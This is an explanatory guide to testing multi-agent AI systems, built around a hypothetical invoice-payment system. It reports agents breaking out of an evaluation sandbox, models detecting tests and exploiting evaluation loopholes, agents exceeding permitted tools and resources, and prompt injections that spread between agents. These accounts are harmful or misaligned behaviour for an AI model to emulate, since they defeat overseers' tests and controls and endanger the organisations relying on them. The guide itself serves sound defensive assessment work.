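The 39% appears to be the basis for the "roughly 40%" that Reid and colleagues cite in discussing multi-agent systems. It comes from a 2023 version of GPT-4 working alone, so it does not measure leaks between agents or the behaviour of current models. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step did not lower the rate, which was then 40%. An older model, InstructGPT, leaked the secret in only 9% of summaries but left out information that everyone needed in 64% of them. An assessor who tests for leaks should therefore also check that the agent passes on what it should.

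Later work suggests that newer models have the same problem. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites tests in which models correctly identified sensitive content 98% of the time but leaked it in about a third of interactions. A vendor's evidence that its model can recognise confidential data is therefore weak evidence that an agent will withhold it. The paper also cites research on piecing together secrets from several harmless answers. For instance, one agent might confirm that the company paid a law firm in May, and another that a supplier's contract ended that month. Step-by-step reasoning blocked only 31% to 39% of such reconstructions.

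*PiSAs* (2026) reports tests of systems whose agents exchange data between several users, and no configuration achieved acceptable privacy. Dividing up the data or changing the agents' memory only moved the leaks elsewhere. The data were synthetic and all the users were cooperative, so the results do not cover deliberate attempts to extract a secret. If the company gives each manager a separate conversation with the coordinator, the assessor should next examine the notes file, where details from both conversations may still end up.

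### Whether a person's approval is a real check

The clerk is the only person who can stop a payment in the invoice system. The questions that apply to a link between agents also apply to the clerk's approval.

| Question | Payment agent to clerk |
|---|---|
| What passes | The supplier's name, the amount and the account number, with buttons to approve or refuse |
| On whose authority | The head of accounts payable, who lets the clerk approve payments above $5,000 |
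| How the receiver checks it | The clerk compares the account with the register |
| If wrong | The clerk may catch a wrong account, unless the register contains the same one |
| If late | The payment waits, or goes through if the software treats silence as consent |
| If malicious | An attacker splits the amount to avoid the clerk, or hides one altered request among many genuine ones |
| If missing | The clerk does not see the payment, as is normal for amounts of $5,000 or less |
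| Who would notice | Whoever checks the bank statement, if they compare accounts as well as amounts |
| Whether the company can undo it | Yes, until the bank sends the money |

The approval screen shows only the last step of a chain. The clerk sees an $8,000 payment to an account that matches the register, but not that the account was changed two hours ago because of a note based on an email from an address the supplier had never used. Each of these missing facts is recorded in some log. Nguyen and colleagues warn about this problem but do not measure it, so a company has to find out how its own screens perform.

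A better screen would show when the account last changed, which agent changed it and what prompted the change. It would also list other recent payments to the same account, including those below the threshold, to reveal any large sum split into smaller payments. Conventional software should assemble this history from the logs, because a clerk who reads a summary written by the payment agent is relying on the component that the approval is meant to check.

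Even a good approval screen doesn't help if the clerk has no time to read it. Suppose confirming an account by phone takes six minutes and the clerk has five hours a day for approvals, enough to confirm 50 payments. If the agents submit 80, the clerk has to leave 30 waiting or approve them without a call. Reid and colleagues advise setting a maximum workload per reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down or the company should add reviewers. They also list figures that a company can track, such as the share of requests that reviewers refuse and the time spent on each one, since a clerk who approves everything in four seconds is probably not checking accounts.

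The most direct test is to insert requests that the assessor knows are faulty. Suppose the assessor prepares 30 requests with altered accounts and arranges for the bank connection to block any that the clerk approves. The clerk catches 27 with unlimited time and access to the logs, but 12 on an ordinary working day using only the normal screen. The company could then repeat the test with the better screen and the ordinary workload to learn how much of the gap comes from missing information and how much from haste.

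Reid and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers a completed job and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where they could have intervened. This exercise suits the clerk, who may make the right decision about each payment without knowing that the register has changed. The clerk should also be able to freeze all payments while someone investigates a suspicion, because refusing one payment does not help much if 40 smaller ones are going to the same account.

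### What to ask when the other agent is closed to inspection

Suppose the company lets its intake agent exchange messages with a supplier's billing agent. The assessor cannot read the billing agent's instructions or logs, but the company can ask the supplier about it and write the important answers into a contract. The assessor should ask:

- who is responsible for the agent, and what it has authority to agree to on the supplier's behalf;
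- what the terms in its messages mean;
- which other organisations receive the company's data;
- how long the supplier keeps logs, and whether it will share them after an incident;
- how much notice it will give before changing the agent's model or tools;
- whether it can provide a test version;
- how the two companies will reverse a mistaken transaction, and who pays for it.

The question about terms is necessary because the two sides can use the same word differently, as with the field names in the standards. The supplier's agent might call an invoice "approved" because the sales manager has approved it for sending, while the payment agent could treat the word as approval to pay. Both agents would be following their instructions, and neither company's logs would contain an error.

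The company and its supplier have to agree on how to handle reversals before the first transaction. Once a commitment or a piece of data has crossed to another organisation, the company cannot take it back alone. It needs the supplier's cooperation or, failing that, has to go through a contractual dispute or a court case. These take days or months, while agents can complete a transaction in seconds. A short delay before any commitment becomes binding gives people time to catch a mistake while the company can still correct it by itself.

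The assessor can check some of the supplier's answers from outside. For example, the intake agent could ask about 40 invoices whose status the company already knows and ten invoice numbers that do not exist. If the billing agent reports that three of the invented invoices are unpaid, the company knows not to pay based on that agent's reports alone. A perfect score would be less informative, because a dishonest operator could answer routine questions correctly and lie only about a new bank account, and the supplier could change the agent the next day.

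The company's own controls are the more reliable protection. A counterparty's message alone should never trigger a step that the company cannot undo. If the billing agent reports an unpaid invoice, the company can check its own records, but a message about a new account should go to a person, who phones the supplier on the number in the signed contract.

In an open environment there may be no contract and nobody to ask. A supplier may refuse to answer, or may not know how its vendor built the agent. The assessor should record each missing answer as unknown and assume the worst plausible case for that interaction. For example, if the supplier will not say who can read the company's questions, the intake agent should send nothing the company would mind a competitor reading.

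## Testing the assembled system

The assessor can use a list of interactions to see where the system could fail, but has to run the agents together to find out whether it does. Reid and colleagues recommend putting all the agents, configured as they will be in use, into a controlled environment where they can interact for many rounds. Tests that ask one agent one question generally miss failures that take time to develop and spread.

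### How agents can pass alone and fail together

Suppose the company tests three of its invoice agents separately and each gets a perfect score.

| Agent | What its own test checks | What the test takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | The note matches the supplier's email | Someone else will check that the email is genuine |
| Records agent | The register matches the note | Someone has checked the note |
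| Payment agent | The payment matches the instruction | The account belongs to the supplier |

A fraud that starts with a stranger's email about new bank details gets through all three agents, because each one does what its test rewarded. Making the agents more accurate would not help, and an intake agent that sometimes miscopied account numbers would cause a few of these frauds to fail.

To find this failure, a test has to start with a forged email and end at a simulated bank. Its pass condition also has to cover the whole system, for example by requiring that the money reach an account the supplier had confirmed.

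### From a sandbox to a live trial

Reid and colleagues advise starting with few agents and few possible actions, then adding complexity as confidence in the controls grows. The programme below applies this advice to the invoice system, using hypothetical numbers.

The first stage uses a sandbox, a closed copy of the system with a fake mailbox, invented suppliers and a simulated bank. The assessor starts with the intake and records agents and gives them read-only access to the register. Once these agents have handled a batch of ordinary invoices, the assessor lets the records agent edit the register, then adds the coordinator and the payment agent. If a new failure appears, the assessor checks the latest change first. The assessor counts how many invoices end in the right payment and how many actions exceed an agent's intended authority, including actions in runs that end correctly.

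A company should also test the sandbox itself, because it may not contain the agents being evaluated. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were under evaluation at the time. Reid and colleagues suggest having a tester take the place of the agent's model and try to get past the restrictions with the agent's own tools. This tests the restrictions regardless of what the model would have done.

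In the second stage, the assessor introduces faults one at a time.

| Where | Fault | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | The payment confirmation reaches the coordinator 90 seconds late | Payments made for that invoice |
| Handoff | A note arrives without an amount | Whether the payment agent asks or guesses |
| Memory | The notes file contains an old account number as well as the current one | Later payments that go to the old account |
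| Tool | The register gives two different answers to the same question | Whether the records agent reports the conflict |
| Agent | The records agent stops responding | Whether payments continue without it |

The late confirmation could cause a double payment to the supplier if the coordinator waits 60 seconds, sends the task again, and the payment agent treats it as a new task. Tests of each agent alone would miss this if the stand-in for the other agent always answered promptly.

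For each fault, the assessor records whether the system contained it, amplified it or recovered from it. To judge this, the assessor also runs the same invoices without the fault and compares the results. Suppose one false note leads to one wrong payment among the next 40 invoices, and a person then corrects it. That is much less worrying than a note that the agents copy into 15 other entries.

The third kind of test uses adversarial inputs. The tester should begin with attacks that need only an outsider's access, which for this system means sending emails and publishing web pages. A second set of attacks can assume that the attacker already controls one agent. The assessor should report the two sets separately, because attacks in the second set work only if the attacker can first take control of an agent, which may be difficult.

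Some malicious instructions tell each agent that reads them to pass them on. To see how far one would spread, the tester can put a harmless marker in it, such as an unusual word, and then search every message and file for that marker. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, so testers can take some of their examples from real attempts.

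The fourth stage is a longer run, perhaps six simulated months of invoices, without clearing the notes file, because some faults appear only with time. Reid and colleagues cite evidence that models get worse at withholding confidential information as interactions grow longer. They also point out that existing conformity tests measure how readily an agent adopts a wrong answer, but not how firmly it keeps that answer afterwards. To test this, the assessor could plant a false statement about a supplier on day 5, correct it on day 10, and count the later payments that still rely on it. Plotting errors per hundred invoices by week also helps, because a low average can hide a rising trend.

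The last stage is a limited live trial. For the first two weeks, the agents could propose payments for 20 real suppliers while a clerk who cannot see the proposals processes the same invoices. If the two sets of payments agree closely enough, the agents could pay those suppliers for a month, with a one-day delay on each payment and a cap of $5,000 a day. The assessor measures disagreements, corrections by staff and complaints from suppliers. The company should decide before the trial what would end it, such as one payment to an unconfirmed account. A trial of this size can reveal common problems, but evidence about rare ones requires many more runs.

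### What to record outside the agents' own reports

If the payment agent reports that it paid invoice 1047 once, the assessor still has to check the simulated bank. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessAudit, a test framework built around this kind of independent evidence. It records every tool call with its inputs and result, every use of a resource, and every message with its sender and recipient. It also saves the state of the environment before and after the run. The agents never see the scoring rules, which the framework loads only after the run.

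For the invoice system, the assessor needs the bank's record of payments, all past versions of the register and the notes file, the clerk's decisions, and a log of network traffic. These records should be stored where the agents have no write permission.

An incomplete log can make a run look safer than it was. For three of the harnesses in their study, Liu and colleagues took the record from session files that the harness itself wrote. Their software therefore flags any run with no tool calls and no final answer, because the likely explanation is a missing file or a silent crash. An assessor should also compare the log's totals with outside records. If the bank shows 41 payments and the agents' log shows 40, the run should not count as a pass until someone has explained the difference.

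### One agent and several agents on HarnessAudit-Bench

Liu and colleagues used the framework to create HarnessAudit-Bench, a set of 210 tasks in eight domains, such as finance and healthcare, divided into 24 scenarios. The requests are ordinary, such as processing a refund, but the tasks are difficult because the agents can also reach unsuitable tools and other people's records. Each task involves three to seven agents, with an average of 4.6.

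The researchers tested ten configurations. Seven models ran in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Three of them also ran in their developers' own harnesses: two Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in Codex.

The main safety score has no pass mark. For each type of boundary, a run's score starts at 1 and loses 0.30 for a serious violation, such as using a forbidden tool, and 0.15 for a minor one, such as using a tool the task did not need. It cannot fall below 0. The researchers also ran a version in which one agent did all the work.

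| Boundary | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Using only suitable tools | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Using only permitted resources | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Keeping sensitive information from the wrong agents | Does not apply | 0.58 |
| Contacting only permitted agents | Does not apply | 0.84 |

The average penalty for tool use was therefore four times as high with several agents (0.36) as with one (0.09), and the average penalty for resources was about two and a half times as high. The agents mostly contacted the right colleagues but told them too much.

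Some of the difference in scores may come from longer runs, because the penalties are not adjusted for how much the agents did. Suppose one agent makes ten tool calls, one of them a minor violation, and scores 0.85. Four agents that make 40 calls between them with the same error rate would commit four minor violations and score 0.40. The comparison therefore does not show that an agent becomes more careless when it works with others. A company would still care about the extra violations, since it wants the job done safely however many calls that takes.

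The team can also break a rule that the single agent cannot. A coordinator commits a violation if it uses a tool meant for a specialist, but a single agent has only one role. Liu and colleagues do not state which models the comparison covers. The team's resource score of 0.63 is hard to reconcile with their main results, where nine of the ten configurations scored between 0.14 and 0.46, so the comparison probably used a different set of runs. They also ran each task only once by default. It is reasonable to conclude that dividing work among agents creates more opportunities for violations, but not that violations would increase fourfold in another system.

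In the main results, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw scored 0.74 for completing tasks and 0.34 for respecting boundaries, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 and 0.77. A company comparing the two only on completed work would choose the configuration with far more violations.

The harness made a large difference too. GPT-5.4 scored higher on completion in Codex than in OpenClaw (0.76 against 0.66), but its boundary score fell from 0.53 to 0.34. The researchers attribute the fall to the model taking many more actions in Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on both measures when it was run in Claude Code instead. An assessor therefore cannot rely on a score from a different harness, even for the same model.

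Liu and colleagues also introduced faults into 105 of the tasks, with five variants of each, or 525 cases in total. Average scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.24 when a tool's output contained hidden instructions, from 0.26 to 0.38 when the goal was ambiguous, and from 0.33 to 0.68 when a tool failed. For these cases they did set a threshold, counting a run as stable at 0.8 or above, and all the averages were below it.

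The overall score is the boundary score multiplied by a weighted average of the other results. The paper's text gives the best overall score as 0.32, but its results table shows 0.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The higher figure fits the formula, since 0.77 × (0.7 × 0.56 + 0.15 × 0.56 + 0.15 × 0.42) is about 0.41.

### What TrinityGuard's 7.1% pass rate means

*TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 300 multi-agent workflows for 20 types of risk and reported an average pass rate of 7.1%. Another program generated the workflows, which covered seven kinds of work, including coding and scheduling.

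| Level | Types of risk | Example | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 8 | Following malicious instructions | 6.8% |
| Communication | 6 | Accepting a message from an impostor | 13.2% |
| Whole system | 6 | One failure spreading to every agent | 1.3% |

The average pass rate is correct if each type of risk counts equally: (8 × 6.8 + 6 × 13.2 + 6 × 1.3) ÷ 20 = 7.07%. A pass means a language model acting as judge found no violation in one adversarial test case, so the result does not mean that 93% of ordinary jobs go wrong or that 93% of the workflows are unsafe in normal use.

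A system's pass rate depends largely on the mix of test cases. Suppose a system withstands seven of 100 attacks. If the testers added 900 ordinary requests and the system handled them all safely, its pass rate would rise from 7% to 90.7% without any change to the agents.

The attacker's powers matter as much. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the attacker could forge messages between agents, plant false memories, add malicious tools and impersonate trusted agents. A stranger who can only email the invoice system has none of these powers at the start. One of the 20 risks, insufficient monitoring, depends mainly on the software around the agents, so a company could probably improve that result by adding logs, without changing how its agents behave.

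Wang and colleagues then tested four example systems built by people, with three to eight cases for each risk. In total, the systems passed 47 of 480 cases, or 9.8%. A research system passed 20 of its 120 cases and a financial one passed six. The generated workflows had a similarly low overall pass rate but did well on "excessive agency", meaning actions beyond the agent's task, while the four example systems failed all 12 of their cases for that risk. There are too few cases for an assessor to rank designs from these results.

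TrinityGuard did not run the same tasks with a single agent, so it cannot show how much risk the additional agents created. Its whole-system tests may have been harder than its single-agent ones. The list of attacks is more useful than the average, because an assessor can turn each attack into a test of a particular link.

### Why a test result may not hold in use

Every sandbox omits some features of the real system. Reid and colleagues explain that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and that the same starting state can lead to different outcomes. Testers therefore simplify the system, which makes it less like the one in use. In their earlier report, Reid and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, such as simulations, records of real use and deliberate attacks, because each has different weaknesses.

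A company can also check how realistic its sandbox is. If the intake agent fetches two web pages per invoice in the sandbox and seven in the live trial, the test invoices are probably too simple. The company could replace them with past emails from suppliers, after removing private details.

Agents can also change how they work together during a run. The payment agent might come to treat the word "checked" in the notes as proof that someone has phoned the supplier, although the records agent uses it for any entry without a typing error. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no way to communicate and did not use language models, but the case shows how harmful behaviour can develop when each program only responds to the others.

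Longer runs from several starting points can reveal some of this. The company can also keep the tests relevant for longer by limiting adaptation in the live system. For instance, it can clear old notes each week and define words such as "checked" in every agent's instructions. If it replaces one agent, it should repeat the tests with all the agents, since the others may respond differently to the new one.

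The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities may therefore go unnoticed before release. In a multi-agent system, one agent that recognises the test could mention it in the notes file, where all the others would read it.

An assessor can look for this by changing only what the agents are told about the situation. Reid and colleagues suggest statements such as "you are being evaluated" and "no monitoring is active". If the invoice agents commit 6 violations in 300 runs with the first statement and 21 in 300 with the second, the assessor should distrust the lower figure. Equal results would be less informative, because an invented supplier name or an unusually tidy mailbox might reveal to the agents that both versions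 are tests. Realistic data makes this less likely, and so does a live trial, where there is no pretence to detect.

A model used as a judge may have the same weaknesses as the agents it assesses. In HarnessAudit-Bench, GPT-5.4 was both a tested model and the judge. Fixed rules produced the boundary scores, so the overlap mainly affects the stability scores, the ratings of individual actions and part of the completion score. TrinityGuard depends on a model's verdicts throughout, and Wang and colleagues leave the study of how accurate those verdicts are to future work.

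Using a judge from another developer helps only partly. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Where possible, the assessor should use a fixed rule instead, such as whether the account number matches the one the supplier confirmed. People should check a sample of the remaining verdicts, including the passes. If a judge passes 950 of 1,000 runs and a person finds violations in 4 of 100 randomly chosen passes, the judge probably missed violations in about 38 of the 950.

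### Testing with other organisations' agents

If the intake agent exchanges messages with a supplier's billing agent, the company cannot put the whole system in its own sandbox. Reid and colleagues describe two alternatives. Both organisations can test jointly by placing their agents in a shared environment and sharing the results, or the company can build simulated counterparties and test its own agents against them.

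Joint testing is more realistic, because it includes the supplier's actual instructions and its understanding of words such as "approved". It can also reveal failures that neither side would think to simulate. But the supplier has to cooperate, and it might enter a more cautious agent than the one it uses with customers. The contract should require the same configuration in testing as with customers, and a new test after major changes. The agents' goals also have to be realistic. Reid and colleagues note that deceptive bargaining and similar failures arise only when the parties have different goals, so a test in which both agents only try to complete a sale would miss them.

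Simulated counterparties are easier to arrange and can be run every night, but they are only as realistic as the company's assumptions. Reid and colleagues mention using copies of the company's own agent, but copies will tend to interpret messages the same way, so they are poorly suited to finding misunderstandings. The company should also build counterparties that are careless, that use different terms, and that lie about bank details. Simulation may be the only way to include a dishonest supplier, since one is unlikely to volunteer for a joint test.

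For regular suppliers, the company could use simulations during development and hold a joint test before the agents exchange anything that leads to a payment. Reid and colleagues report that researchers are still developing shared environments for such tests, so the company and its supplier may have to build their own. Until a supplier that connects its agent later has taken part in a joint test, the intake agent can answer its questions about invoices, while a person handles any request to change an account.

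## How much testing a safety claim needs

Suppose the assembled invoice system processes 3,000 test invoices and never pays the wrong account. A system that occasionally pays the wrong account could produce the same record by luck. A short calculation shows how high the tested system's failure rate could be.

### The limit after tests without a failure

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, for example, 300 runs would all succeed about 5% of the time. When all n runs succeed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n.

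| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures the limit allows at 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 a day |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 a day |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
| 2,995,731 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every 100 days |

A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 runs requires 2,995 test runs without a failure. Even then, the tests cannot rule out ten failures a day at a company with 10,000 daily runs, though the true number may be much lower.

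*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of meeting the limit, because that probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

If one run fails and the company does not change the system, the same claim needs about 4,740 runs in total. The assessor should set the number of runs in advance, because extending a test until the result looks good makes the limit too low.

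### Testing pairs or the whole system

It may be easier to test one link at a time than to assemble the whole system. The four invoice agents have 12 directed pairs. To keep the whole system below 1 failure in 1,000 runs, the assessor could allow each pair an equal share of the risk, which is 1 in 12,000 if every run uses each link once. Any of the 12 limits could be wrong, so to have 95% confidence in all of them, the assessor must also divide the 5% chance of error by 12, leaving about 0.42% for each pair. Each pair then needs ln(0.05/12) ÷ ln(1 − 1/12,000), or about 65,800, trials without a failure, for a total of about 789,000.

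The total is much smaller if the assessor needs only one limit, for the system as a whole. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derive such a limit from separate tests of a system's components. They had nuclear power stations in mind, where testers sometimes had access to only one component. If the invoice system fails whenever any pair fails, their method requires about 2,996 clean trials per pair, or 36,000 in all.

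This works because the 12 failure-free records count together. If the whole risk of 1 in 1,000 were in one pair, that pair would pass all 2,996 of its trials about 5% of the time. If the risk were spread evenly, all 36,000 trials would also succeed about 5% of the time. The 65,800 figure applies when the company needs a separate limit for every link, perhaps to keep the other results after changing one of them.

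Testing the whole system takes only 2,995 runs, because each run exercises all the links at once and the assessor checks the final outcome. The runs have to include the same mix of invoices as real work.

Even 789,000 pairwise trials would miss failures that need three agents. One example is the fraud that starts with a stranger's email, which tests of single agents also miss. In tests of pairs, the intake and records agents pass if the register matches the email, and the records and payment agents pass if the payment matches the register.

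### What makes the formula wrong

The formula applies only if test cases resemble real ones, runs are independent of one another, and testers notice every failure. Bishop and Povyakalo take these conditions from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems. The conditions suit a reactor's shutdown system. The computer-based system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 at 99% confidence. The correct response to almost every emergency was to shut down the reactor.

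Failures are harder to recognise in agents' work. If the model that judges the runs misses half the failures, 2,995 apparently clean runs support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 500.

The independence of the tests is also doubtful. The shutdown system resets after each use, so every test starts from the same state, but the invoice agents carry their notes file from one run to the next. Test cases can be too similar as well. Suppose the 3,000 test invoices are 60 originals with 50 small variations of each. If the variations never affect the outcome, the assessor has in effect run only 60 tests, and the upper limit is 4.9% instead of 0.1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation.

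The mix of cases can matter even more. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives an example of 3,000 tests without a failure, divided into five classes, one of which has only six tests. If real use matches this mix, the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure is about 0.1%. If the smallest class grows from 0.2% of real use to 10.2%, the limit rises to about 4%, because six tests are weak evidence about a tenth of real use.

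In the invoice system, that class might be emails about new bank details. Another 300 tests of it without a failure would bring the limit back down to about 0.2%. With 300 extra such tests in every class, or 1,500 in all, the original limit would hold for any change of up to ten percentage points in the mix.

An attacker can change the mix by sending only emails from the class with six tests. The other 2,994 tests are then irrelevant, and the limit is 39%. Even that figure assumes the attacker picks emails from the class at random, whereas a real attacker looks for wording that works and reuses it. If only one email in 100,000 would fool the agents, 3,000 random tests would probably miss it, but someone who found it could send it every day. A count of clean runs is therefore weak evidence of safety against deliberate attacks, and a company needs people who actively search for emails that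 fool the agents.

Changing a model, tool or permission creates a different system. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that even a repair can add a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it can make the software. Without evidence that a change is harmless, the count of clean runs restarts at zero. A company that can test 500 invoices a day needs six days to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 again. If one of its tool servers changes every week, the claim will be up to date for about one day in seven.

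### Why two checkers may be little better than one

A company might add a second checker to catch altered invoices that the first misses. Suppose each checker misses 10% of them. If their misses were independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of altered invoices, or 10 of every 1,000, would get past both. If they always missed the same invoices, the second checker would add nothing, and 100 of every 1,000 would get past both.

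Two checkers can miss the same invoices more often than multiplying their miss rates suggests, even if neither influences the other. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 altered invoices are crude and both checkers always catch them, while 200 are subtle and each checker has a 50% chance of missing any one of them. Each checker misses 100 invoices, or 10%. Both miss the same quarter of the subtle ones, which is 50 invoices, or 5% of the total. Multiplying the two 10% miss rates would give only 1%.

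Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that when a program fails on an input, the input is probably a hard one, so programs written by other teams are more likely to fail on it too.

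Language models have a similar problem. Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed two sets of multiple-choice results in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, which is the figure cited earlier.

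| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, as did models of similar size. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies, so using the two best models available may not provide two independent checks.

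These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the chance that a second checker misses what the first one missed. They matter most when a system treats agreement as confirmation. If two agents misread an account number in the same way, a program that compares their answers will let the payment through.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (October 2026) suggests that this problem persists in newer models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority of them would be right more than 99% of the time. Both studies used exam-style questions, so the rates for invoices could be quite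 different.

The company can measure the overlap directly by planting altered invoices and counting how many get past both checkers. If none of 299 do, the 95% upper confidence limit on the joint miss rate is 1%. Without such a test, the assessor has to judge how likely independence is. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, start from the assessor's probability that the two checkers do no worse together than independent ones would. If this probability is 90%, each checker misses 10% of altered invoices, and the two might otherwise always fail together, the expected joint miss rate is at most 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

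### The classic limits on testing for rare failures

Testing becomes impractical when failures have to be very rare. Littlewood and Strigini considered a common requirement for passenger aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that if software has run for some time without failing, and an observer has no other information, there is an even chance that it will run for the same time again without failing. An even chance of a billion more hours without a failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

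Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in the same year. For a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight, they calculated an expected test time of more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Fixing faults as they are found does not remove the need for long testing, because the most frequent faults appear first and later fixes improve reliability less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost 12-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold.

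Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years would shrink to 16 days. The invoice system is closer to this exception than to an aircraft, since the company can run many copies in parallel. At 10,000 test runs a day, testing a claim of 1 failure in a million would take 300 days, provided nothing in the system changed in the meantime.

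In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier work and denied having set a numerical limit on what testing can show. They said the limit depends on the system and the money available. They also wrote that cheaper computing had made very long simulations possible, but that doubts about whether the test equipment was correct then became more important.

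The other option is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed a lower probability had to have separate protection. For the invoice system, a payment delay or a clerk's phone call could provide that protection. The company decides how rare the remaining failures must be.

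### Using what the assessor already knows

An assessor rarely starts with no information, since the company may have built similar systems whose record is evidence about the next one. If all n earlier systems met their target and the assessor had no other information, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. This assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity for software.

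Conservative Bayesian inference combines a belief of this kind with test results. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes the conservative method, which starts from a partial statement, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The assessor considers every set of probabilities that fits the statement and uses the one least favourable to the system.

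Suppose the assessor is 80% confident, before any tests, that the invoice system fails less than once in 10,000 runs, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. In the least favourable case, there is an 80% chance that the rate is 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000. After n runs without a failure, the odds in favour of the lower rate are 0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ to 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ. These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, after about 1,730 runs.

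An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 830 runs, while one who starts with 50% needs about 3,270, more than the 2,995 given by the simple formula. If the initial 80% confidence covers only the 1-in-1,000 target itself, no number of clean runs will raise it. In the least favourable case, a system that meets the target and one that misses it are both so close to 1 in 1,000 that testing cannot tell them apart.

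*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that relatively high prior confidence could make the required amount of testing feasible for self-driving vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists later extensions. One allows deployment in stages, starting with limited exposure and expanding as safe operation adds evidence. Another allows evidence gathered before a system change to count afterwards, assuming the change was an improvement.

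All of this depends on whether the initial confidence is justified, which is hard to establish for language-model agents. Reid and colleagues report that there is often no consensus on how to measure even a single agent's failure rate. An assessor who claims 90% confidence before testing should be able to point to records from similar systems.

### Extrapolating from failures that are common enough to count

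Testers can also estimate the rate of rare failures from the rate of more common ones. Suppose that in 10,000 runs, 100 payments are wrong by more than $10, ten by more than $100 and one by more than $1,000. Each tenfold increase in size makes an error ten times rarer, so extending the pattern suggests that one run in 100,000 would be wrong by more than $10,000.

Predicting large errors from the trend in small ones assumes that both have the same causes. But the small errors might come from misread digits and the large ones from forged emails, in which case the trend is no evidence about the large ones.

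Butler and Finelli show by example how such reasoning can mislead. If two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours and are independent, they should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would still most likely show no joint failure, and so would appear to confirm independence.

### Proofs about permissions

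Some safety claims need no sampling. Suppose conventional software between the payment agent and the bank rejects payments to any account that the supplier has not confirmed. If an assessor can prove that every payment goes through this software and that no agent can alter the list of confirmed accounts, then no email, including an attacker's, can cause a payment to an unconfirmed account. This still holds if the model is replaced, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

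A proof of this kind assumes that the assessor's description of the system is complete and correct. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that proofs can contain mistakes, and that even a correct proof applies to a description of the product, not to the product itself. If the assessor forgot to include an administrator account that can edit the list, the proof would be worthless.

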